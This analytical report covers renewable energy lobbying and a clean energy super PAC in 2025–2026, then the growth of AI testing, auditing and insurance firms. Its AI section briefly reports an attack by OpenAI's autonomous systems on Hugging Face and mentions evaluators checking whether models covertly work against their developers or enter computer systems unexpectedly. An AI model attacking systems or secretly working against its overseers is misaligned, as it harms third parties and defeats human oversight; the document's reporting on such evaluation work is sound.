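The American Clean Power Association, the largest renewable energy trade group, spent $3.8 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2025. It had spent only about $510,000 in each of the previous two quarters, according to an earlier Axios report, and had never exceeded $700,000 in a quarter since its launch in 2021. Cama and Brugger (2025), in *Lobbyists spent millions to save green energy. Wins were few*, compared other groups' spending with that of a year earlier:

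| Organisation | Spending, April to June 2025 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| American Clean Power Association | $3.8 million | More than six times as much |
| Solar Energy Industries Association | $950,000 | More than double |
| First Solar, a panel maker | $520,000 | More than double |
| Sunrun, a rooftop solar company | $320,000 | More than six times as much |
| Tesla | $320,000 | Double |
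| Vestas North America, a turbine maker | $100,000 | More than triple |

The campaign hired Republican lobbyists and emphasised jobs. The solar association warned that repeal threatened 330,000 jobs and handed out stickers with Trump's slogan "energy dominance". Michigan Public (2025) reported that a political committee called Protect Our Jobs ran advertisements against House Republicans who had supported the bill, and that one advertisement featured a Republican electrician who worked in solar energy.

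The renewable industry spent about $40 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, compared with about $71 million for oil and gas and nearly $75 million for electric utilities, according to Inside Climate News' *The Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (2025). These totals cover lobbying on every subject, so the amount each side spent on the tax credits is unknown from these figures. They also aren't comparable to Brulle's ten-to-one ratio, which covers only climate lobbying and groups the opponents differently.

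Money does not seem to have decided the outcome. Over the six months, the American Clean Power Association spent $4.3 million and the American Petroleum Institute spent just under $4 million. Some utilities also tried to protect wind and solar power from the Trump administration, but David Pomerantz of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, said they had "basically failed at every turn". Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises the oil industry, argued that oil companies could spend less because the White House already agreed with them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive and Trump's largest campaign donor, also failed to stop the bill. The Senate passed it hours after he promised to support challengers to Republicans who voted for it.

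The timing of the spending may have mattered more than the amount. The association's spending jumped only after Republicans had won the election and begun to write the bill. Tom Pyle, the president of the American Energy Alliance, said wind and solar companies had built relationships with Democrats and environmental groups rather than with Republicans. Clean energy groups had tried to reach Republicans before the election, but lawmakers have less reason to take a political risk for a company they have known for a few months than for one they have worked with for years.

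### Whether the lobby failed

Muresianu concluded from the fight that climate advocates should return to carbon pricing, because the theory that green subsidies would create durable support had been "mugged by reality". His criticism of the subsidies is stronger than his case that a carbon price would have lasted. A carbon price would have faced the same Congress without factories in Republican districts to defend it, and the Senate had rejected one in 2010, when Democrats controlled both chambers.

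The industry's lobbyists compared the result with full repeal. Every Republican had voted against the original law, so "anything north of complete repeal was a win", said Colin Hayes, whose firm represents clean energy and battery companies. By this standard, about 40 percent of the money at stake was saved, but the industry's lobbyists were not responsible for all of that, because oil companies, farmers and nuclear plant owners would have defended some of the tax credits anyway.

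The changes between drafts are a better measure of what the industry achieved. The House bill would have given developers 60 days to start construction, and the final law gave them a year. House Republicans had also planned to restrict transferability, but the final law kept it. The 14 Republicans who had asked for three changes in May got at least part of each. Removing the wind and solar tax was a less impressive victory, because nobody had publicly proposed the tax until a few days before the Senate voted.

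The lawmakers who won the largest changes had made party leaders doubt they would vote for the bill. In the House, these were the Freedom Caucus members who wanted faster cuts, and in the Senate, Murkowski, who wanted slower ones. The credits' defenders in the House had enough votes to defeat the bill in both May and July, but had given their leaders little reason to think they would vote against it. The fourth of the five steps therefore held only in part. Republicans listened to the industry when they could help it at little political risk, but few feared it enough to oppose Trump.

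Jason Grumet, the head of the American Clean Power Association, admitted that the industry had failed to appreciate how badly Republicans wanted to undo Biden's policies. He still thought the industry had helped prevent a worse result. Abigail Ross Hopper, the head of the solar association, said she could not think of anything they should have done differently.

The repeal side did not get everything it wanted either, but Pyle was pleased with the deadlines. One of his highest priorities was to end the wind and solar credits before Trump left office, because past expiry dates had given the industry time to wait for a friendlier Congress. Under the new law, a wind or solar farm begun after 4 July 2026 could qualify for the credits only if it was running by the end of 2027, about a year before the end of Trump's term.

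## The industry turns from persuasion to election spending, 2025 to 2026

A year after Congress cut clean energy tax credits, the industry was building faster than ever. Its trade groups responded to the cuts by looking for measures that both parties might support. Some of its investors instead began spending millions of dollars to defeat the industry's opponents in elections.

### Record construction and a warning

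Developers added a record amount of wind, solar and battery capacity in the first half of 2026, but Jason Grumet, the head of the American Clean Power Association, warned that growth could fall off a "cliff". He expected the drop to show in 2028 or 2029, according to *Renewables boom faces a Trump-era cliff* (Harder, 2026). Power projects take years to plan and build, so many of those that opened in 2026 began before Trump returned to office. Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, called the figures "a carryover from the policies of the past". The drop would also come soon after the last deadline for the wind and solar credits, at the end of 2027.

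Grumet put more blame on permits than on taxes. The financial firm Lazard found that renewables were still the cheapest new source of power without subsidies, although its comparison does not account for variation in wind and sunshine. The industry had expected "some return to normalcy" once Congress settled the tax question. Instead, by the association's count, federal agencies took at least 17 actions to restrict development. They halted offshore wind leasing, added political reviews to permits and delayed the Pentagon's checks on onshore wind farms. Federal courts blocked several of these moves. Agen denied that the administration opposed all renewable energy, but said wind and solar could not meet the country's power needs and depended on Chinese equipment.

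Some House Republicans had asked for this kind of obstruction. When the Senate gave wind and solar developers an extra year to start building, Chip Roy of Texas said his group would need assurances that the administration would not carry out the credits as written. Davidson, Portuondo and Cama could not establish whether he got them (*What's next for IRA tax credits?*, 2025). Either way, a concession that a lobby wins in Congress can lose much of its value when agencies apply the law.

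Forecasts of the damage differ widely. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Trump's energy policy could prevent the construction of 540 gigawatts of renewable power, more than half of what the group had expected developers to build, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Trump's energy policy could cost US 540 GW of renewables, says NRDC*. Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, a commentary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modeled the 2025 budget act against the IRA and Biden's power plant rules and found that 74 percent of the new clean capacity expected between 2025 and 2035 would still be built, and 67 percent of the emission cuts would still occur. Bermel's two scenarios differ in tax law and environmental regulation, so the model may understate the effect of blocked permits. If so, the industry's future depends at least as much on the agencies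 that issue permits as on the tax credits it fought for in 2025.

That may be why the association did not make restoring the credits its priority. In July 2026 Grumet told reporters that nothing would hurt the industry more than Congress restoring the credits in one budget bill and removing them in another. Like the Kansas wind companies in 2015, the association valued certainty more than the largest possible subsidy. Tamborrino (2026), in *Clean energy trade group turns federal focus to manufacturing, transmission incentives*, reports that Grumet wanted federal incentives for domestic factories and power lines, which he thought a divided government might support. The 2025 law had already treated factories better than wind and solar farms.

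### A super PAC built for revenge

Tom Matzzie, the founder of the electricity retailer CleanChoice Energy, thought the industry had lost in 2025 because nobody in Congress was afraid of it. He formed a super PAC, the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, with Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who invests in clean energy, and Michael Brune, a former head of the environmental group Sierra Club. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Corporate Knights' *There's a super PAC battling anti-clean energy forces in the U.S.* reports that the coalition had commitments of $20 million during the primaries and hoped to spend up to $30 million by November.

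Its first targets were members of the Freedom Caucus, who had pushed hardest to end the credits. Larsen called Roy "the biggest enemy for solar in Congress", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Crypto Billionaire Taps Scandal-Tarred Crypto Critic To Meddle in GOP Primaries*. Roy had not become an ally of the industry even though, according to *Wealthy Investors Are Targeting Foes of Clean Energy, and They Want Revenge* (2026), his state had more wind power than any other and the second most solar power, and wind and solar brought in nearly $300 million a year in state and local taxes.

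The coalition took part in six primary contests and got the result it wanted in all of them:

| Primary contest | What the coalition did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas attorney general (Republican) | Attacked Chip Roy | Roy lost by about 10 points |
| House seat in Iowa (Republican) | Supported Mariannette Miller-Meeks against an opponent of renewables | Miller-Meeks won |
| South Carolina governor (Republican) | Attacked Ralph Norman | Norman came a distant third |
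| House seat in Tennessee (Republican) | Spent $2 million against Andy Ogles and for Charlie Hatcher | Ogles lost by more than 6 points |
| Senate seat in South Carolina (Republican) | Spent $1 million against Norman | Norman lost by 5 points |
| Rhode Island governor (Democratic) | Attacked Dan McKee for blaming high energy costs on clean power | McKee lost |

Most of the ads did not mention energy. Ads against Roy and Norman accused them of disloyalty to Trump, and ads for Miller-Meeks showed her posing with him. The coalition tested different messages and used whatever worked best. Matzzie found Republican primaries cheap to influence because many of their voters get their news from a few conservative outlets, such as Fox News, Truth Social and Rumble.

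In Tennessee, the coalition spent more than three times as much as either campaign. It called the incumbent, Andy Ogles, "Lyin' Andy" and introduced voters to his challenger, Hatcher. Matzzie said that the share of Republican primary voters who had never heard of Hatcher fell from about half to a quarter in three weeks. Ogles lost despite Trump's endorsement and more than $700,000 from the Freedom Caucus's fund.

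These six results are better evidence of the coalition's influence than its general election record, because a national swing towards Democrats cannot explain who wins a Republican primary. They are still weak evidence, because the coalition chose its races. If it had no effect and each race was a coin toss, it would have won all six only once in 64 tries. But if it picked races that its side already had an 80 percent chance of winning, it would have won all six about a quarter of the time without having any effect.

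Several of its targets had other problems. Ogles was being criticized for remarks about Muslims and gay people, and he had to win over unfamiliar voters after his district was redrawn. In the Senate race, Trump campaigned for Norman's opponent, Darline Graham, the sister of the late senator whose seat they were contesting. Norman and Ogles both complained about the outside money, and Ogles said the coalition wanted to "make an example out of me". Matzzie's supporters can cite these complaints as proof that the strategy works, but losing candidates also have reasons to blame somebody else for their defeats.

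### The 2026 midterms

In October the coalition said it would spend $15 million against Republicans in seven House races. SEJ's *Clean-Energy Super PAC Names Its Target List For General Elections* (2026) lists Lauren Boebert of Colorado and Scott Perry of Pennsylvania among the targets. Mihan and Fankhauser had once listed Perry as a possible defender of the credits. The coalition later expanded the campaign to 18 races.

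Two days after the vote, before all the results were final, Matzzie estimated that his side was on track to win 12 or 13 of the 18 races (Heatmap News, *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap*, 2026). Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy's enemies in Congress* reported that most of the Republican lawmakers on the coalition's list lost, including Boebert.

The coalition was proudest of defeating Victoria Spartz in a normally safe Republican district in Indiana. Afterwards it emailed reporters a statement that ended, "We want her to know it was us." Matzzie said the coalition had spent $2 million in the district, more than both campaigns combined. Heatmap News checked federal records and found that this might be true, if one ignores spending by other outside groups.

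But Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so almost any group that had backed them could claim success. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) used federal filings up to 13 November to calculate how much of each group's general election spending had supported a winner or opposed a loser:

| Group | Spending in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| HMP, which supports House Democrats | $275.8 million | 91 percent |
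| CLF, which supports House Republicans | $221.5 million | 4 percent |
| Americans for Prosperity Action, a conservative group | $91.4 million | 2 percent |
| Defend American Jobs, a cryptocurrency group | $72.5 million | 22 percent |
| LCV Victory Fund, an environmental group | $44.5 million | 97 percent |

The Republican groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars and lost nearly everywhere, so the national mood evidently mattered more than money. Most Republicans backed by AI industry super PACs also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The coalition planned to spend $15 million, or about $2 million on each of its seven main races, while HMP spent an average of almost $5 million on each of its 57. Matzzie's estimated win rate of about 70 percent is also no higher than one would expect in such a year. But it counts races rather than dollars,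 and some of the coalition's targets held seats that Democrats rarely win.

A fairer test would compare the districts the coalition targeted with similar ones it ignored. Suppose the Republican share of the vote fell by 6 points in the ignored districts and by 7 in the targeted ones. The coalition's work would then have lowered the Republican share by about one point. In a two-party race the Democrat gains that point, so the work could have decided only races won by less than two points.

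Energy costs seem to have hurt Republicans, though not necessarily because of the lost tax credits. The League of Conservation Voters' *The Energy Election* (2026) argues that voters punished Trump's party for rising energy costs, with electricity bills up by as much as 18 percent since he took office. The league campaigns for Democrats, so it had an incentive to read the result this way. It also blames the war in Iran for high petrol prices, and voters who were angry about those may have had no opinion on wind farms. But a Republican who lost over energy bills might be more reluctant to obstruct cheap power, whatever role the coalition played.

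### Fear or friendship

Matzzie wants lawmakers to worry that "a couple million dollars" could be spent against them in their next race, according to E&E News' *Emboldened clean-energy donors eye big campaign spending*. He does not think he needs to prove that his advertisements decided any race. Even a politician who expects to survive such an attack has to raise more money to answer it. David Roberts, who interviewed Matzzie for the podcast Volts, agrees that politicians respond more to threats to their re-election than to arguments about costs and jobs. He writes in *The PAC taking out clean energy opponents* (Roberts 2026) that the oil, gun and cryptocurrency lobbies have all understood this.

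The 2025 repeal supports them. Republicans who defended the credits knew about the factories in their districts and voted for the bill anyway, while the members who changed it most had made their leaders doubt they would vote yes. But Republicans would have to weigh their fear of the industry against their fear of Trump. As an invented example, suppose a vote against clean energy carries a 20 percent risk of an advertising campaign that lowers a Republican's chance of re-election by 5 points, while a vote against Trump carries a 50 percent risk of a primary challenge that lowers it by 20. On average, the first vote would lower that chance by 1 point and the second by 10. The industry's threat would then matter only on details that Trump cares little about.

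The coalition's messages may even make this problem worse. In its advertisements against Roy and Norman, it told Republican voters to reject politicians who were not loyal enough to Trump, who wants less wind and solar power. Roy lost to a candidate who promised to be more helpful to the president, so other Republicans could reasonably conclude that they should follow Trump more closely. The defeat of Ogles is a more useful example for the industry because Trump had endorsed him.

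The punishment is also only loosely tied to how politicians voted. Miller-Meeks received the coalition's help although she, like nearly every other House Republican, had voted for the 2025 budget act. Sparing friendly Republicans gives others a reason to be polite about wind and solar power, but gives those spared little reason to vote against their party the next time the credits are at stake. The primaries also did little to make Congress friendlier to renewable energy, because Roy and Norman were running for other offices and Hatcher had never championed it.

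Republicans may also come to see clean energy as a branch of the Democratic Party. Matzzie used to work for the progressive group MoveOn and the Democratic National Committee. The Daily Signal's *Climate Activist Money Meddles in GOP Primaries, Using MAGA Messaging* reports that Larsen has promised to help Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, in the 2028 presidential primary. Conservative outlets presented the coalition's primary advertising as outside interference, and its seven main targets in November were all Republican races. Brune hopes that a more intimidating industry will make clean energy "a bipartisan issue" again. The campaigns for Miller-Meeks and against McKee show some willingness to cross party lines, but a Republican who expects to be attacked in every general election has nothing to gain from cooperating.

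Tim Pawlenty, a former Republican governor who now heads the Solar Energy Industries Association, said his group was "in the business of making more friends, not more enemies". Steve McBee, a clean energy investor, is also trying to build support in both parties. In May 2026 he launched Amped, which encourages people who work in the industry to speak up in politics. *Giving clean electricity a political voice of its own* (Roberts, 2026) lists getting better information to lawmakers among Amped's aims. McBee thinks the IRA was well designed but that its supporters did too little to tell voters and their representatives about the jobs. The surveys on who got credit for new projects support his point about voters, but it is weaker for lawmakers, many of whom already knew about the jobs and still voted for repeal. McBee regards Matzzie's campaign as a useful part of a broader effort, and the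 two could work together if trade groups stay friendly while other groups make threats.

So far, few companies seem willing to pay for the threats. Known gifts include $200,000 from Mark McCall and $50,000 from Jigar Shah, who both once ran the Energy Department's loan programme, and $50,000 from Matzzie himself. The president of Nextpower, which makes solar equipment, and the developer Summit Ridge Energy were also large donors. But Roberts asked whether the coalition represented a real change in the industry or "just one billionaire's money". Solar companies that give nothing avoid offending the White House and still benefit if lawmakers fear the industry, which is the kind of problem Olson described. If the coalition depends on Larsen, who made his fortune in a different industry, it may end when he loses interest.

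### What the new Congress could restore

The Congress elected in November does not meet until January 2027, so it has not yet been able to restore any credits. Some Democrats want to restore them. When the repeal passed in 2025, Jennifer McClellan of Virginia said she would try to bring the credits back "as soon as possible". Pramila Jayapal of Washington wanted a broader programme that relied less on the tax code, because the IRA had spent its money too slowly.

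Democrats could pass new credits through budget reconciliation with a simple majority in each chamber, but Trump could veto them until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. A trade like the one in December 2015, when Democrats accepted oil exports in return for wind and solar credits, is more plausible. The industry is divided over whether to ask for new credits, and some companies have told Democrats not to pursue them.

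Faster permits were a more immediate goal. At the end of September, Senate negotiators were close to a bipartisan deal to speed up approval of all kinds of energy projects. Democrats had asked for assurances that stalled wind and solar farms could go ahead. Grumet wanted Congress to pass the deal before the end of the year, and a White House official warned that the administration's commitments "will not remain frozen indefinitely" if lawmakers delayed.

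## The market that AI rules and commitments have created for testers, auditors and insurers, 2023 to 2026

Laws gave wind and solar companies a market, and the companies then lobbied to keep it. The nearest equivalent for AI rules would be AI assurance firms, the for-profit and nonprofit organisations that test, audit, secure, certify or insure AI systems. Demand for their work grew between 2023 and 2026, but much of that demand came from voluntary promises and ordinary customers rather than from laws. Some of the best-known testers also refuse payment from AI companies, so more work does not always bring them more income.

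### Who does the testing, and who pays for it

The British government's technology department estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the United Kingdom, employed about 12,600 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies and software companies that also sell other things. A consultancy that lost its AI audits could fall back on its other business, as a carmaker can fall back on petrol cars.

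The organisations that test the most advanced models are much smaller. METR, an American nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its website lists more than two dozen technical staff. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it free access to their models. METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

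Other evaluators combine research with products or paid services. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, also offers software for monitoring AI agents. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs, has attracted much more money than the nonprofits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

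Investors have also funded security testing. Pattern Labs, which attacks models to find weaknesses before criminals do, renamed itself Irregular and announced $80 million in funding in 2025. Its customers include AI companies.

In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. A company can pay an accredited auditor to certify that it follows the standard, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not show that a particular model is safe. Britain and the United States also set up government institutes in 2023 that test models without charging developers.

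### What the law requires

New York City created one of the first markets for legally required AI audits. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by researchers at Cornell University, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. Either way, few employers became customers for auditors, so the process stalled at the first of the five steps.

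The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more companies, but it lets most of them check their own work. It classes AI as high-risk when companies use it for purposes such as hiring, lending or marking exams, and the maker of a high-risk system must show that it meets the law's requirements before selling it. The maker needs an outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, many of which already needed outside approval under older laws. The Act therefore creates more work for consultants who help companies prepare than for independent auditors.

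These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A firm that had hired staff for the original deadline would have had to pay them while it waited for customers. American wind developers had a similar problem when they did not know whether Congress would renew their tax credit.

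Since August 2025 the Act has separately required developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and to try to make them misbehave. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to use qualified independent ones unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show regulators in some other way that it complies with the Act.

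American states have mostly required the largest developers to disclose information. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans and report how much they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to SB 53. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI relied on impact assessments that companies could write themselves, and lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

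Rules that cover thousands of companies, including most of those in the AI Act, tend to let the companies assess themselves, while perhaps a dozen developers face a stronger expectation of outside testing. So few buyers can support some specialists, but probably not an industry with employees in many legislators' districts.

### What companies have promised

Companies were using outside testers before governments asked them to. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's support for independent evaluations before release to GPT-4, launched in March 2023. A list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also begins that month, with an assessment of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would let outsiders test their models' security. Sixteen companies made broader safety promises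 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

By 2025, outside testing was a routine part of some releases. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American institutes had helped test its o3 model. The testers received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

The promises grew more specific in September 2026, when outside testing became a public issue. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links the change to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said it would place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats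 these promises as the start of the new demand for outside evaluators.

On 29 September, after making these promises, six of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sceptically summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

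The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that each company promised to set up a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor before the end of 2026. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to check that models behave as intended and to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. The companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

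Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore sign a contract in December and keep its promise without publishing any findings for years.

Even if every company hires an auditor, the accord will create only a small market. If each paid a hypothetical $10 million a year, the total would be $60 million, a small fraction of the British government's estimate of the assurance market in the United Kingdom alone. Some auditors may not be paid at all. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its agreements with outside assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, and at least two of those assessors take no money from OpenAI.

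### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside tester usually sees a model shortly before its release and has to rely on the developer to explain how it was trained. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine internal tools, records and unreleased models. This access can reveal problems that a test of the finished product would miss, but it also puts more of the company's secrets at risk.

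Anthropic went furthest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and Accenture, a consultancy with more than 700,000 employees, as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but that Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

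OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Its four assessors have narrower tasks:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions and must approve some contact with employees |
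| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed | The first phase covers one large training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

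These limits affected METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

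Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check how well it supports the conclusions. METR thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. NPR found that the report had still alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation of companies that use AI to build more powerful AI.

The OpenAI agreements contain similar trade-offs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

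Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the terms of a six-week project. Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

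Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It had already published principles for assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is normal practice in computer security, where publishing a flaw early can help attackers, but it also lets the company influence when bad news appears.

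### Insurers exclude AI losses and sell separate cover

A company can be liable for what its AI does even where no law mentions AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on the airline's website gave wrong advice about a refund. Many ordinary business insurance policies were written before such cases and neither explicitly cover nor exclude them, so insurers may have to pay for a risk they didn't consider when setting premiums.

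Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer similar exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Insurers have little history of AI losses on which to base prices. They can usually cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same day, but they fear that a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of customers at once.

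Businesses whose insurance excludes AI losses look for separate cover, and the insurers that sell it want evidence about the AI system first. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla assesses a system before covering it, and the policy may pay out if the system later performs much worse. For example, a customer might have a claim if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year with $15 million from investors, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits against that standard.

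Testing can pay for itself even when no rule requires it. Suppose a company has a 2 percent annual chance of an AI failure that costs $5 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If testing and repairs halve that chance, the expected loss falls by $50,000. An insurer could reduce the annual premium by up to that amount, and the company would save money if the testing and repairs cost less than the reduction.

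This works best for ordinary business losses. The largest AI developers face possible claims far beyond what insurers will cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Insurers are therefore more likely to require tests of a bank's chatbot than of a new frontier model, where an accident could be much worse.

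### What would remain without the rules and promises

Security testing would probably lose the least. Companies buy it because break-ins are expensive and their customers ask about security. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, bought AI security start-ups in 2024 and 2025, which suggests they expected to sell the service to ordinary businesses. Certification would lose more because some companies seek certificates to prepare for the AI Act, although others need them to reassure large customers. Insurers would still want tests as long as courts held companies responsible for what their AI did.

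The British market is a rough test of this, because the United Kingdom had no general AI law when the government counted its 524 firms. But many of those firms served customers who had to follow data protection or medical device laws, and some were presumably preparing clients for the EU's rules. An assurance industry can therefore exist without a national AI law, but the count doesn't show that it can exist without regulation.

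Bias audits in New York and the outside assessments that only the AI Act requires would mostly disappear if the laws requiring them were repealed. Both markets are small, so losing them would seriously hurt a few specialists but have little effect on the industry as a whole.

It is harder to tell whether testing of the most advanced models depends on rules and commitments. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers to share their safety test results with the government, and METR still published assessments with OpenAI and Anthropic in February and April. This doesn't show that outside testing would continue without rules or commitments, because the order had never required outside testers and the companies' earlier voluntary promises remained. Some testing before release probably would continue, since it began before any of these rules and developers benefit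 from finding dangerous flaws before the public does.

Access to internal models and records is much less secure. It depends on promises that are only a few months old, and a company could narrow or end it when the current agreements expire. If that happened, donors could still pay METR's staff, and METR could still test publicly available models, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. But it would no longer see what companies train and use privately, and donations could not replace that access.

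## Would AI assurance firms defend and extend AI rules?

AI assurance firms are too new to have much of a political record, but some older industries also make money from other companies' need to obey the law. Makers of vehicle emission controls, hazardous waste firms and accountants all gained customers from regulation and later lobbied or sued to protect it. Whether this helped the public depended on which rule they defended.

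### Industries that already sell compliance

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 aimed to cut the main pollutants from cars by 90 percent. Carmakers responded with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* credits the converters with large cuts in carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, so this industry's interests mostly matched the public's.

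The makers of these devices have their own trade association, MECA, which acknowledged in its *Comments of the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association* (2025) that its industry exists largely because of regulation. In its *Press Releases*, MECA praised the stricter greenhouse gas standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted for vehicles in March 2024. When the Trump administration proposed to abolish all such standards the next year, MECA asked the EPA to lower them instead. It warned that abolition could waste tens of millions of dollars of investment at many member companies, but it agreed that the 2024 rules had assumed ambitious sales of electric vehicles. The EPA abolished the standards anyway in its *Final Rule* (2026). Axios' *A new voice in the auto emissions standards debate* (2018) reported a similar campaign by parts suppliers in Trump's first term, and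 that administration weakened the standards too.

MECA had a commercial reason to accept lower standards. Electric cars have no exhaust to clean, so converter makers prefer rules that make petrol engines cleaner to rules that replace those engines. But many of MECA's members also make parts for batteries and electric motors. *Comments of the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association* (2022) supported California's plan to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035, while stressing what better engines could achieve until then. A compliance industry may therefore support a phase-out if its members will have something else to sell.

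Hazardous waste firms went further and sued the EPA for being too lenient. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. U.S. E.P.A.* (1988), their trade group and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, persuaded the D.C. Circuit to overturn the agency's refusal to list recycled oil as hazardous.

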